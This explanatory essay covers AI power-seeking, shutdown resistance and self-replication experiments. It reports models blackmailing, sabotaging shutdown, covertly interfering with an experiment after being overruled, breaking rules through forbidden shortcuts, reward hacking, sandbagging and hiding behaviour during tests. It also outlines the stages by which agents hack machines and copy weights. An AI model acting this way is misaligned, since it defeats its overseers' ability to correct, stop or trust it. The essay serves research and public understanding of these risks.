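Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a mathematical version of this argument. They defined the "power" of a situation as the average value it offers across a wide range of possible goals, and proved that, in many kinds of environment, the best strategies for randomly chosen goals tend to lead to situations with more power. But a real model's goals are not random, and training doesn't produce perfect strategies, so the theorem alone doesn't show how a real model will behave.

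The bigger gap in the argument is that it doesn't show how much power an agent would seek. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people pursue money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. An agent that gains 0.2 points by disabling a switch has a reason to disable it, but no obvious reason to seize a power station as well, unless that would raise its chance of finishing by enough to justify the effort and risk. *The Veto Variable*, which builds on Bostrom's thesis, concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

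### The off-switch game

Giving the agent the same point if someone switches it off might remove the incentive. It would then have no reason to disable the switch, but it could also collect its point by switching itself off straight away. Researchers who studied this problem in 2015 found that they could at best make a robot indifferent to being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different solution, in which the robot is uncertain what its task is worth. Stuart Russell, who passed on the executive's remark about Chernobyl, was a co-author.

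In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but doesn't know whether its plan would benefit her. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for her to either allow it or press the off switch. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the plan is worth 1 point to her and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 points on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the human knows what is good for her, she will allow the plan when it helps and stop it when it doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.7 points on average.

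Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational human, waiting is never the worse choice, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way. If U is the plan's value to the human, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of two quantities:

- P(U > 0) × the average of U when it is positive
- P(U < 0) × the average of −U when it is negative

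In the example these are 0.7 and 0.3, so waiting gains 0.3 points. The gain comes from the information in the human's decision. A robot that treated the off switch as a random hazard, like lightning, would learn nothing from it and have no reason to leave it alone.

The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and human error can reverse it. The table continues the same example and adds a human who makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

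| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, if the human never errs | Wait, if the human errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

In this simple version, the robot should wait only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the mathematics and again finds that a very certain robot has less reason to defer to an irrational human. If AI systems become better informed than their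 supervisors, they will be in the car's position more often.

The robot also has no reason to defer if it doesn't want what is best for the human. The argument assumes that it does and is only unsure of the details, but goal misgeneralisation is a failure to instil the intended goal. For example, an agent that has learned to run to the end of the level gains nothing by asking humans whether they want it to collect coins.

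### Tests of blackmail and shutdown

Researchers have tried to measure real models' propensity to act on such incentives by putting them in situations where they would benefit from disobeying. The best-known attempt is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces. As Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, some of the models in these scenarios resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage and even murder.

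In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In about 84 percent of runs it threatened to expose the affair, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. In a harsher scenario, an executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. On average the models cancelled it about 60 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 94 percent of runs. The article mixes results from several studies, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

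Palisade Research, an American safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced resistance in most models but had mixed results with xAI's Grok 4. Grok resisted in 92.6 percent of runs under the original instructions and in 72 percent when Palisade explicitly told it to comply. The figure rose to 97 percent when Palisade moved that order into the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to carry the most authority. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models also resisted more often when Palisade told them they would never run again.

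In 2026 researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect one another. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI system's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials if the two had worked well together before (Fortune, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). Instrumental convergence doesn't explain this very well, because Gemini's own survival was not at stake. It may have been imitating the loyalty people show to colleagues in its training text.

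### Contrived scenes and unclear orders

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Chimpanzees learned over a hundred signs and seemed to combine them. Herb Terrace, one of the scientists, then systematically reviewed recordings of his own chimp, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think researchers who test AI models for scheming may be prompting the models in much the same way.

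Summerfield and colleagues object mainly that the story in the blackmail test left the model hardly any other way to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, as Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material. The test shows that models *can* produce blackmail, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so in an ordinary office. Many studies also lack a control condition. A model ordered both to finish its task and to shut down may waver simply because the orders conflict. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend, where wavering could not be mistaken for a survival instinct. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

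In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team ran something close to the missing control. They rebuilt Palisade's maths test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed the instructions, and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
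| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

The 7 percent compliance rate overstates the model's resistance, because the team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. A model that stopped to save its answers failed along with one that tried to disable the shutdown. Still, the rise to 100 percent is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive, which should have appeared when the model learned that it would be wiped. With the clearest instructions, o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini also showed no resistance in 500 runs each.

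Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. Its wording also worked less well than DeepMind's in DeepMind's own version of the experiment. So the result depends on the exact wording of the instructions, and a developer can't count on finding the right wording for every situation. DeepMind concluded that the test shows a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions and is poor evidence that models pursue their own agenda.

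Readers of DeepMind's post disagreed about what this meant. One argued that a model that obeys a very clear order may still have had a reason to resist, which the order outweighed. Developers can forbid interference with shutdown, but they can't list every other harmful shortcut that might help with a task. One of the investigators replied that the model had only noticed that this shutdown would stop this task, which is different from having a general tendency to preserve itself. The reader thought a model wouldn't need that tendency to resist, since a more capable one could make the same observation about many more tasks.

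The reader has a point about danger. The agent in the worked example has no survival instinct either, yet it disables the switch to gain a fifth of a point, and it would be just as hard to stop as one that was afraid of dying. But the investigator is right about how much the experiment shows. If models resist shutdown only to follow their instructions, that is also good news, because developers can change the instructions.

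### What survives clearer instructions

Some 2025 models resorted to blackmail even after Anthropic added explicit warnings to their instructions. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* recounts this result, although it generally supports DeepMind's position. Some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced only the threat of replacement, with no conflict over goals. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on this test with its newer models. Grok 4 also kept resisting shutdown after Palisade made its orders clearer, but DeepMind did not try its own wording on Grok.

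*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the most careful evidence. It tested ten models on seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, and avoided dramatic threats. In one task, an agent had to keep a company's cloud service running on too small a budget. It could cut usage and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts involved interfering with shutdown controls. Nothing in the instructions suggested the shortcuts. The models took them in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent.

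| Condition (210 runs each) | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, with success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules about the shortcut left vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

Agents seldom took a shortcut unless it was useful, which fits instrumental convergence. The most important result is in the last row: agents broke a clear prohibition in more than a sixth of runs when they had no other way to finish. Telling them how much was at stake made no difference.

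The agents usually tried the official procedure before taking a shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged 83 of the 86 cases to be real shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had started with the official procedure, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the rules. When the budget task was blocked, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and noted that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

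Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding them of the rules cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. Giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck worked equally well. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning against its users.

Models can reward hack even when clearly told not to. *Section 4a* summarizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published report on the new model, which includes a test on programming problems that have no honest solution. The model cheated on 37.5 percent of them, and telling it not to lowered the rate to 20 percent. The same instruction lowered the older Claude Opus 4.6's rate only from 45 to 37.5 percent.

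Lynch and colleagues tested for worse behaviour in invented scenarios. In one, an AI research assistant has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment anyway in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although most sometimes did so openly. Lynch and colleagues had repeatedly adjusted the scenario to bring out such failures, partly by trying it on Gemini, so they warn against using the numbers to rank models. They also mention a case outside the laboratory in which a volunteer who maintains widely used software rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

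### Models that recognise a test

Developers report better behaviour in their latest models, though they are judging their own products. Prompted by the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested whether an agent with a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of runs without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public version, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious flags as Sol's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new worrying signs and says that the company rates a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as a "very low alignment risk".

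Progress has not been uniform, even by developers' own account. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions, did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour.

Astra's results are also harder to interpret than Sol's. In its written reasoning, Astra mentions much more often than Sol that it may be taking a test. Apollo Research, which examined Astra before its release, concluded that this left its tests "somewhat useless", in the words of Transformer, a news site that covers AI. A model that has learned to behave well only when somebody is checking would also score zero. Researchers could once hope to catch such a model by reading its written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed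 Astra to underperform on purpose, it did so undetected.

Suspicion of a test can also make a model behave worse. In DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in 33 percent of the runs in which it did not comply at once. That share was 89 percent when the instructions had warned it that a notice might come. In Lynch and colleagues' scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in secret more often than any other model, and it also most often raised the possibility that it was in a test. But it hid its interference in 7 of the 12 runs in which it raised that possibility and in 4 of the other 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few runs.

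## Can AI systems copy themselves?

An agent with a job to finish has a reason to keep people from switching it off, and a working copy on a machine its operators can't reach would protect it better than almost anything else. This matters only if the agent can make such a copy, which several groups have tested since 2024. They nearly always told the model to try, so most of their results show whether models can copy themselves but reveal little about whether they would try without being told to.

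Copying takes four stages. First, the agent has to get onto another machine by renting one, logging in with details someone has given it or breaking in. Second, it has to move its weights there, along with the software that lets the model use tools. Third, it has to start the copy by installing the right programs, loading the weights into the memory of specialised chips (GPUs) and getting the model to produce answers. Fourth, for copies to multiply, the new one has to be able to repeat these steps on another machine.

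A test becomes much easier if the tester completes one of these stages for the agent, because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an agent succeeds at each of the four stages 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. It will complete all four in about 13 percent of attempts (0.6⁴). If the tester provides the machine and doesn't ask for a second generation, only two stages remain and the success rate rises to 36 percent, even though the agent is no more capable.

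### Copying with access supplied

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed the first successful self-replication by an AI system at the end of 2024. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) built agents on two models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion weights. They avoided closed models such as OpenAI's o1 because an agent built on one has no weights to copy. A copy of the agent's software would still send every question to OpenAI's servers, and would stop working if OpenAI turned them off.

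Researchers told each agent to replicate itself, gave it no steps to follow and did not intervene. Neither agent refused in any of its ten trials. The agent using Llama produced a separate, working copy in five trials, and the one using Qwen did so in nine.

In these trials the copy and the original ran on the same server, which had room for both, so the agents did not have to get onto another machine. Pan and colleagues first used two computers on a local network and saw a copy start on the second. They then moved to a single isolated machine for safety, and they give no success rate for the earlier runs. Only those earlier runs count as self-replication if the term requires a second machine.

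The failures show how limited these agents were. In three trials, Llama never found a way to copy itself. It sometimes overlooked that a copy needs a running model, and once it started a dummy program and treated that as the copy's model. Another agent identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down the one running its own model, which ended the trial.

Pan and colleagues also ran two demonstrations in which a person supplied the intention to replicate. In the first, an agent "avoided" shutdown because they had added code that caught the shutdown signal and ordered the agent to replicate before it was shut down. In the second, they had an agent make a copy of itself and pass on the order to replicate, which the copy obeyed.

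Their second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), covered 32 models. Each agent received login details for a service that opened a second, isolated computing environment on the same physical server for it to copy itself into. It had to log in, transfer its files, install any missing software and start both the model and the agent software. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary programs off the installation list. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones 40 minutes.

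Eleven of the 32 models copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The two best, one of Mistral's large models and a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, each succeeded seven times. A 14-billion-weight Qwen, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded three times. Success rates rose with the models' scores on a general test of ability (the correlation was 0.69), which suggests that models become able to replicate as they get better at programming and using language, even if developers don't aim for it.

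### Was a "red line" crossed?

International statements on AI safety often name self-replication as a red line, something no AI system should be able to do. Pan and colleagues declared in 2024 that existing systems had crossed it. They pointed out that OpenAI and Google had given their flagship models the lowest risk rating for self-replication, while weaker models that anyone could download were already doing it. They warned that, in the worst case, AI systems would take over more and more computers and would "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings".

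One objection is that copying files on request is ordinary computing. Backup software does it every night, and installers put working programs on new machines. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told the Guardian in 2026 that "malware has been moving copies of itself around for decades." He was commenting on a later experiment, and his remarks are reported in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

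Pan and colleagues replied in their 2025 paper that self-replication is "not a simple copy-and-paste", since the copy must run, accept instructions and work without the original. Their records of the trials support this. The agents typically began with a vague plan and filled it in as they ran into obstacles, and successful plans ended up with about 30 parts on average. A fixed script would have stopped at the first missing program unless its author had foreseen the gap. The experiments did measure more than a backup program can do, but the skill involved was roughly that of a competent system administrator.

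People fear self-replication because they imagine AI systems making copies that nobody asked for, on machines that nobody can reach. At Fudan, a person asked for the copy and provided a place to put it. Whether the agents crossed the line depends on how the line is defined. OpenAI's rules at the time described a critical risk as "self-replication with minimal human instruction", and a one-line order is minimal. But if the line means copying without human approval, or onto a machine whose owner has not offered it, the Fudan agents stayed well short of it.

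The results also don't show that the companies misjudged their own models, because the companies ran different tests. OpenAI's included a task with a Bitcoin wallet, and Google DeepMind's had the agent start a machine on a commercial cloud service. A model could fail at these and still copy itself in a laboratory where it is given the login. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' testers didn't bring out the models' full abilities, and they may be right. In one respect the Fudan test was stricter, because its agents had to copy themselves, while the companies' agents had to install a small public model.

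### Scoring the skills one by one

RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the separate skills a model would need to copy itself: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy and keeping it running. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying time on a cloud provider's machines. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60 percent of the time.

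The models were best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to set up a copy and keep access to the machine. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that models would probably fail in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. It had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate.

Separate scores help researchers see which skill is holding a model back. But researchers can't tell from these scores whether a model would complete the whole sequence. The chances of success at each stage multiply, so a weak stage matters more than a strong average.

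### Agents told to keep a service running

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a test that comes closer to measuring models' propensity to copy themselves. Each of 21 models or model variants acted as an agent that had to keep an online service available on a cluster, a group of machines that work together. The agent was itself part of the service, and an automatic process kept removing running instances of it to save resources. The instructions warned the agent about this and told it to take appropriate measures, but didn't mention copying.

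Eighteen of the 21 models started extra instances at least once. This usually didn't help, because they added the instances to the same group and the process kept removing them. Only seven models found the effective solution, which was to set up a separate group that the process wouldn't touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70 percent of its runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 50 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 20 percent, but it also exceeded three instances in 80 percent of its runs, and overshot by more in total than any other model.

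Liu and colleagues call the separate group an "escape" from a "termination threat", but an engineer with the same instructions might well have done the same thing and considered it maintenance. The agents also copied very little in the physical sense. They started new instances from a ready-made package, on a cluster that the operators still controlled, and the closed models among them can't have copied their weights, which were never on the cluster. The overshooting is more worrying, because an agent that starts far more copies than it needs can run up a bill or crowd out other services even if it has no wish to survive.

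In an earlier version of the experiment, the agents had to handle surges in demand. Liu and colleagues report that the threat of a shutdown could lead models to start replicating again even when their instructions prohibited it. This fits *Instrumental Choices*, where agents broke rules mainly when they had no permitted way to finish. All the models in the newer experiment date from 2025 or earlier, although the Shanghai report examines more recent ones for other risks.

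### Breaking in first

In May 2026 Palisade Research, which had run the shutdown tests on o3 and Grok 4, published the first experiment to combine all the stages of self-replication. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) noted in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that the Fudan agents had started with access to the target and that RepliBench had tested its tasks separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, where a pass meant a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds on 7 percent of its attempts would meet that standard.

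| Test | Getting onto another machine | Moving the weights and software | Starting a working copy | Having the copy repeat the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 | Skipped in the main trials | Tested on one machine | Tested | Shown in separate cases |
| Fudan, 2025 | Login details supplied | Tested | Tested | Outside the main trials |
| RepliBench | Scored separately | Scored separately | Scored separately | Not tested |
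| Shanghai, 2026 | Cluster supplied | Ready-made package supplied | Tested | Not tested |
| Palisade, 2026 | Tested, with the target's address supplied | Tested | Tested | Tested with open models |

Palisade's agent began on one machine and had the address of a second machine, which ran a web application with a weakness the researchers had planted. The agent had to find the weakness, use it to take control of the second machine, copy over the weights and supporting software, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a request.

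Closed models can't access their own weights, so Palisade had the Claude and GPT models copy the weights of an open Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. The open models copied their own weights. The figures in the middle column exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Working copies, refusals excluded | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
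| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Claude's rise from 6 to 81 percent in nine months is far too large to be explained by chance in a small number of runs. The true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 18 percent for Opus 4 and from 65 to 90 percent for Opus 4.6, but these ranges are far apart.

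Claude improved mainly at the stages after hacking, which AISI had found to be the weak ones, and became good at them within a year. Opus 4 already took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it moved the weights in only 8, started the copy in 4 and got an answer from it in 2. Opus 4.5 moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs but got an answer in only 6. Opus 4.6 moved them in 35 of 36 and got an answer in 29.

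Air and colleagues emphasize the result for Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model in the table. It has 27 billion weights, anyone can download it, and it needs only a single GPU that rents for one or two dollars an hour, yet it matched GPT-5.4. The comparison is inexact because GPT-5.4 had to copy a much larger model's files, about 119 gigabytes, while the small Qwen copied only its own. The open models also divided the work, with one agent breaking in and a helper doing the copying, so that neither ran out of room for what it had to remember.

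### From copy to copy

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make a further copy. The researchers saved the state of a machine on which the larger Qwen model had set itself up, then used it to launch an attack on a new target with a different weakness. The success rate fell from 19 percent in the first round to 9 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third.

Each figure applies only if the previous round succeeded. If the rounds were independent, an agent starting from scratch would complete all three in about one in a thousand attempts (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). The third-round figure also excludes an unusually large number of refusals. The model refused in 327 of 421 runs, compared with none of 114 in the second round.

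The copies were as capable as the original because their weights were identical, and they took control of the new target in 94 percent of second-round runs. As in the first round, the losses came afterwards. In about half of the runs where the attacking agent took control, it never started a helper, and many of the helpers that did start failed to move the weights or get the copy running. One possible explanation is that a machine an agent has set up for itself is messier to work from than one researchers have prepared.

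For a more realistic demonstration, Air and colleagues rented four machines from three providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one set of instructions and gave it no further help. The agent broke into the second machine, copied itself there and passed on its instructions. The copy did the same to the third machine, and its copy to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes a step, and ended because the researchers stopped it.

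This single successful run proves that an unattended chain is possible, but it doesn't show how often one would succeed. If the small model's 33 percent success rate held at every step, about one chain in 28 would get that far. The researchers had also set up the machines so that each found the next at the same address, which meant that no agent had to search for a target.

### How much the test made easy

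O'Reilly compared Palisade's targets to "soft jelly" and thought the agents would look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues list most of the same limits themselves. Each application had one easily exploited weakness and no defences protecting it. The applications also exposed login details for the machine, which real ones rarely do, so a real intruder would usually need several more steps. Every target had GPUs powerful enough to run the model, unlike most machines on the internet. The test did not require the agents to find such machines, which Air and colleagues think would probably be the main obstacle in practice.

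The size of the files is also a problem. O'Reilly said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be like walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain". Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI move files of that size all the time, and that the agents are harder to spot because they varied their method from run to run. Both can be right, since a transfer that would stand out at an insurance company might pass unnoticed at a business that trains models, which is also the kind of business that has the GPUs.

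In some successful runs, the agents had the target machine download the publicly available Qwen weights from Hugging Face, which avoided a large transfer between the two machines. Nobody had suggested this to the agents. Opus 4.6 did it most often.

The figures for Claude and GPT are limited evidence of self-replication because those models were copying another model's weights. When Opus 4.6 succeeded, it left behind a working Qwen agent, which is a good deal less capable than Opus. To replicate fully, Opus would first have to get its own weights off Anthropic's servers, which no published test has let a model attempt. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thinks a model as powerful as Claude Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself for now because of the resources it would need. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study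 finds*, which quotes Watkins, also quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School, who called Palisade's agent "a worm with a planner attached" but accepted that the speed of improvement was new.

Leaving out refusals is fair if the question is what the models are able to do, because a thief with an open model can remove its training to refuse, and an agent acting on its own initiative wouldn't refuse itself. For a person who simply asks GPT-5.4 to do this, 15 percent is the better estimate. The refusals offered limited protection in any case. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen models refused inconsistently and often agreed when the researchers presented the same task differently.

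### Copying that nobody ordered

Other studies provide some evidence on whether an agent would replicate unasked, mostly from situations that researchers designed to provoke the behaviour. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. In another 2024 study, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that a new model would replace them.

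Pan and colleagues also report cases from their second study in which an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself so that it could carry on. They describe this behavior as spontaneous. But the agent had a long-term goal that a shutdown would have cut short, so these cases resemble the shutdown tests on Gemini and o3, where the results depended heavily on the exact wording of the instructions.

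The most informative of these numbers may come from the control condition in Greenblatt's experiment, where the model was not provoked and tried to copy itself in one trial in 200. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting drive to replicate. They expect such a drive to become more likely as companies train agents for longer jobs, which is what instrumental convergence would predict.

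### Later models

As of November 2026, no one seems to have published a rerun of Palisade's test on the stronger models that followed, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 4.6 already had little room to improve on the test, so a useful follow-up would need defended targets.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tests some of the newer models on a different kind of copying. The question is whether a language model can reproduce as living things do, with small inherited differences that natural selection can act on. Copying the weights won't achieve this, because each copy is exact and so no better adapted than the first.

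Hintze therefore tried a method that allows for errors. A tiny model, with about 1.2 million weights, is trained to output a short program. Running the program builds a new tiny model and trains it to output the same program. Hintze followed one line for three generations and took 20 offspring from each generation. Each time, 14 or 15 of the 20 were exact copies. The rest contained errors that stopped the program from working, as almost any error in a computer program does. When he padded the program with text that had no function, a harmless error appeared, and the next two generations inherited it.

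Hintze then asked other models to write such a program. Five of nine flagship models produced one whose offspring also reproduced, as did two of seven mid-sized open models. None of the 18 smaller models he ran on his own equipment succeeded. Anthropic's filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, even though that model had written every program in the study as his programming assistant.

None of this is the kind of self-replication that worries safety researchers. The flagship model's offspring in this experiment can only recite, and would be no use to an agent trying to avoid shutdown. To reproduce this way, a large model would have to teach its offspring everything it has learned. Hintze tried teaching with one of the smallest practical models. It took billions of words or word fragments and days of GPU time, and the offspring learned only part of what the original model had learned.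 He concludes that large models can't reproduce this way for now, for reasons of both technique and cost.

### What the companies' rules require

In 2024, Pan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all placed self-replication at the highest level in their guidelines for judging risk. Two of the three have since lowered its priority, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to what a model can do, originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger ASL-3, a stricter set of protections. In 2024 the company made it a "checkpoint" that did not in itself require ASL-3, and in 2026 it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, moved replication in 2025 from the risks the company tracks to those it only researches, so the ability no longer blocks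 a release.

Air and colleagues report these changes without giving either company's reasons, but the experiments suggest a case for them. By 2025 a free model that runs on a home computer could copy itself when told to, so a rule based on that ability alone would have covered many harmless systems. Delaying a closed model would still have left the ability freely available. A dangerous replicator differs from a harmless one mostly in its skill at breaking into defended machines and its inclination to try, and a company can test for both without a separate category for replication.

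But a copy outside the company's servers is one of the few things that would leave developers unable to correct a misbehaving model, whatever caused the misbehaviour. If the old threshold was too easy to reach, the companies could have raised it, for instance by requiring that a model be able to get its own weights out of a well-guarded data centre and run them elsewhere. Anthropic instead removed its threshold in the same year that Claude's success rate in Palisade's test reached 81 percent.

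## Could copies survive and spread beyond control?

If a stray copy of a model turns up on a server, the server's owner can delete it. In 2024 METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, described how deleting copies could stop being enough. According to Air and colleagues, METR's "rogue replication" threat model treats AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

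To survive and spread beyond control, the agents must obtain a model's weights, find computing power to run them, and pay for that power or steal it. They must then avoid removal for long enough to make more copies, and become numerous enough to matter. Defenders can stop the process by blocking any one of these steps, but some are much harder to block than others. A company must protect its weights continuously because a single successful theft is enough, and anyone can download the weights of an open model without stealing them.

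METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes plans for the first comprehensive, industry-wide assessment of the near-term risk of losing control of advanced AI. It also describes work on measuring how well automated monitors oversee AI systems, which is relevant to how quickly anyone would notice a copy.

### The reproduction number

Whether copies multiply or die out depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections, and it plays the part that k plays in a reactor. If a copy makes n attempts before its removal, and each attempt succeeds with probability s, then

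R = n × s

The number of copies grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. If R is 2, a single copy has about 1,000 descendants in the tenth generation. If R is 0.9, a thousand copies produce 900 in the next generation, then 810, and the copies die out after producing about 9,000 new ones in total.

A copy replaces itself when R is 1, which takes 1/s attempts. In Palisade's experiments, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 percent of its third-round runs, or about 17 attempts per replacement, and the smaller one succeeded in 33 percent of its first-round runs, or three attempts. But these rates come from undefended test machines with planted weaknesses, suitable GPUs and known addresses. On real networks s is surely lower, and nobody has published a good measurement of how much lower.

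The number of attempts a copy makes depends on how long it lasts. Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant in which organisations took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy that lasted 10 days would make 240 attempts. R would then be about 14 at the lower success rate and 80 at the higher one.

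Those values assume that every copy always has another vulnerable machine to try. The table drops that assumption but keeps the pace of one attempt an hour. It assumes that an attempt succeeds a third of the time on a vulnerable machine and never on a patched one.

| Time before removal | R if every machine is vulnerable | R if 1 in 10 is vulnerable | R if 1 in 100 is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
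| 10 days | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 1 day | 8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
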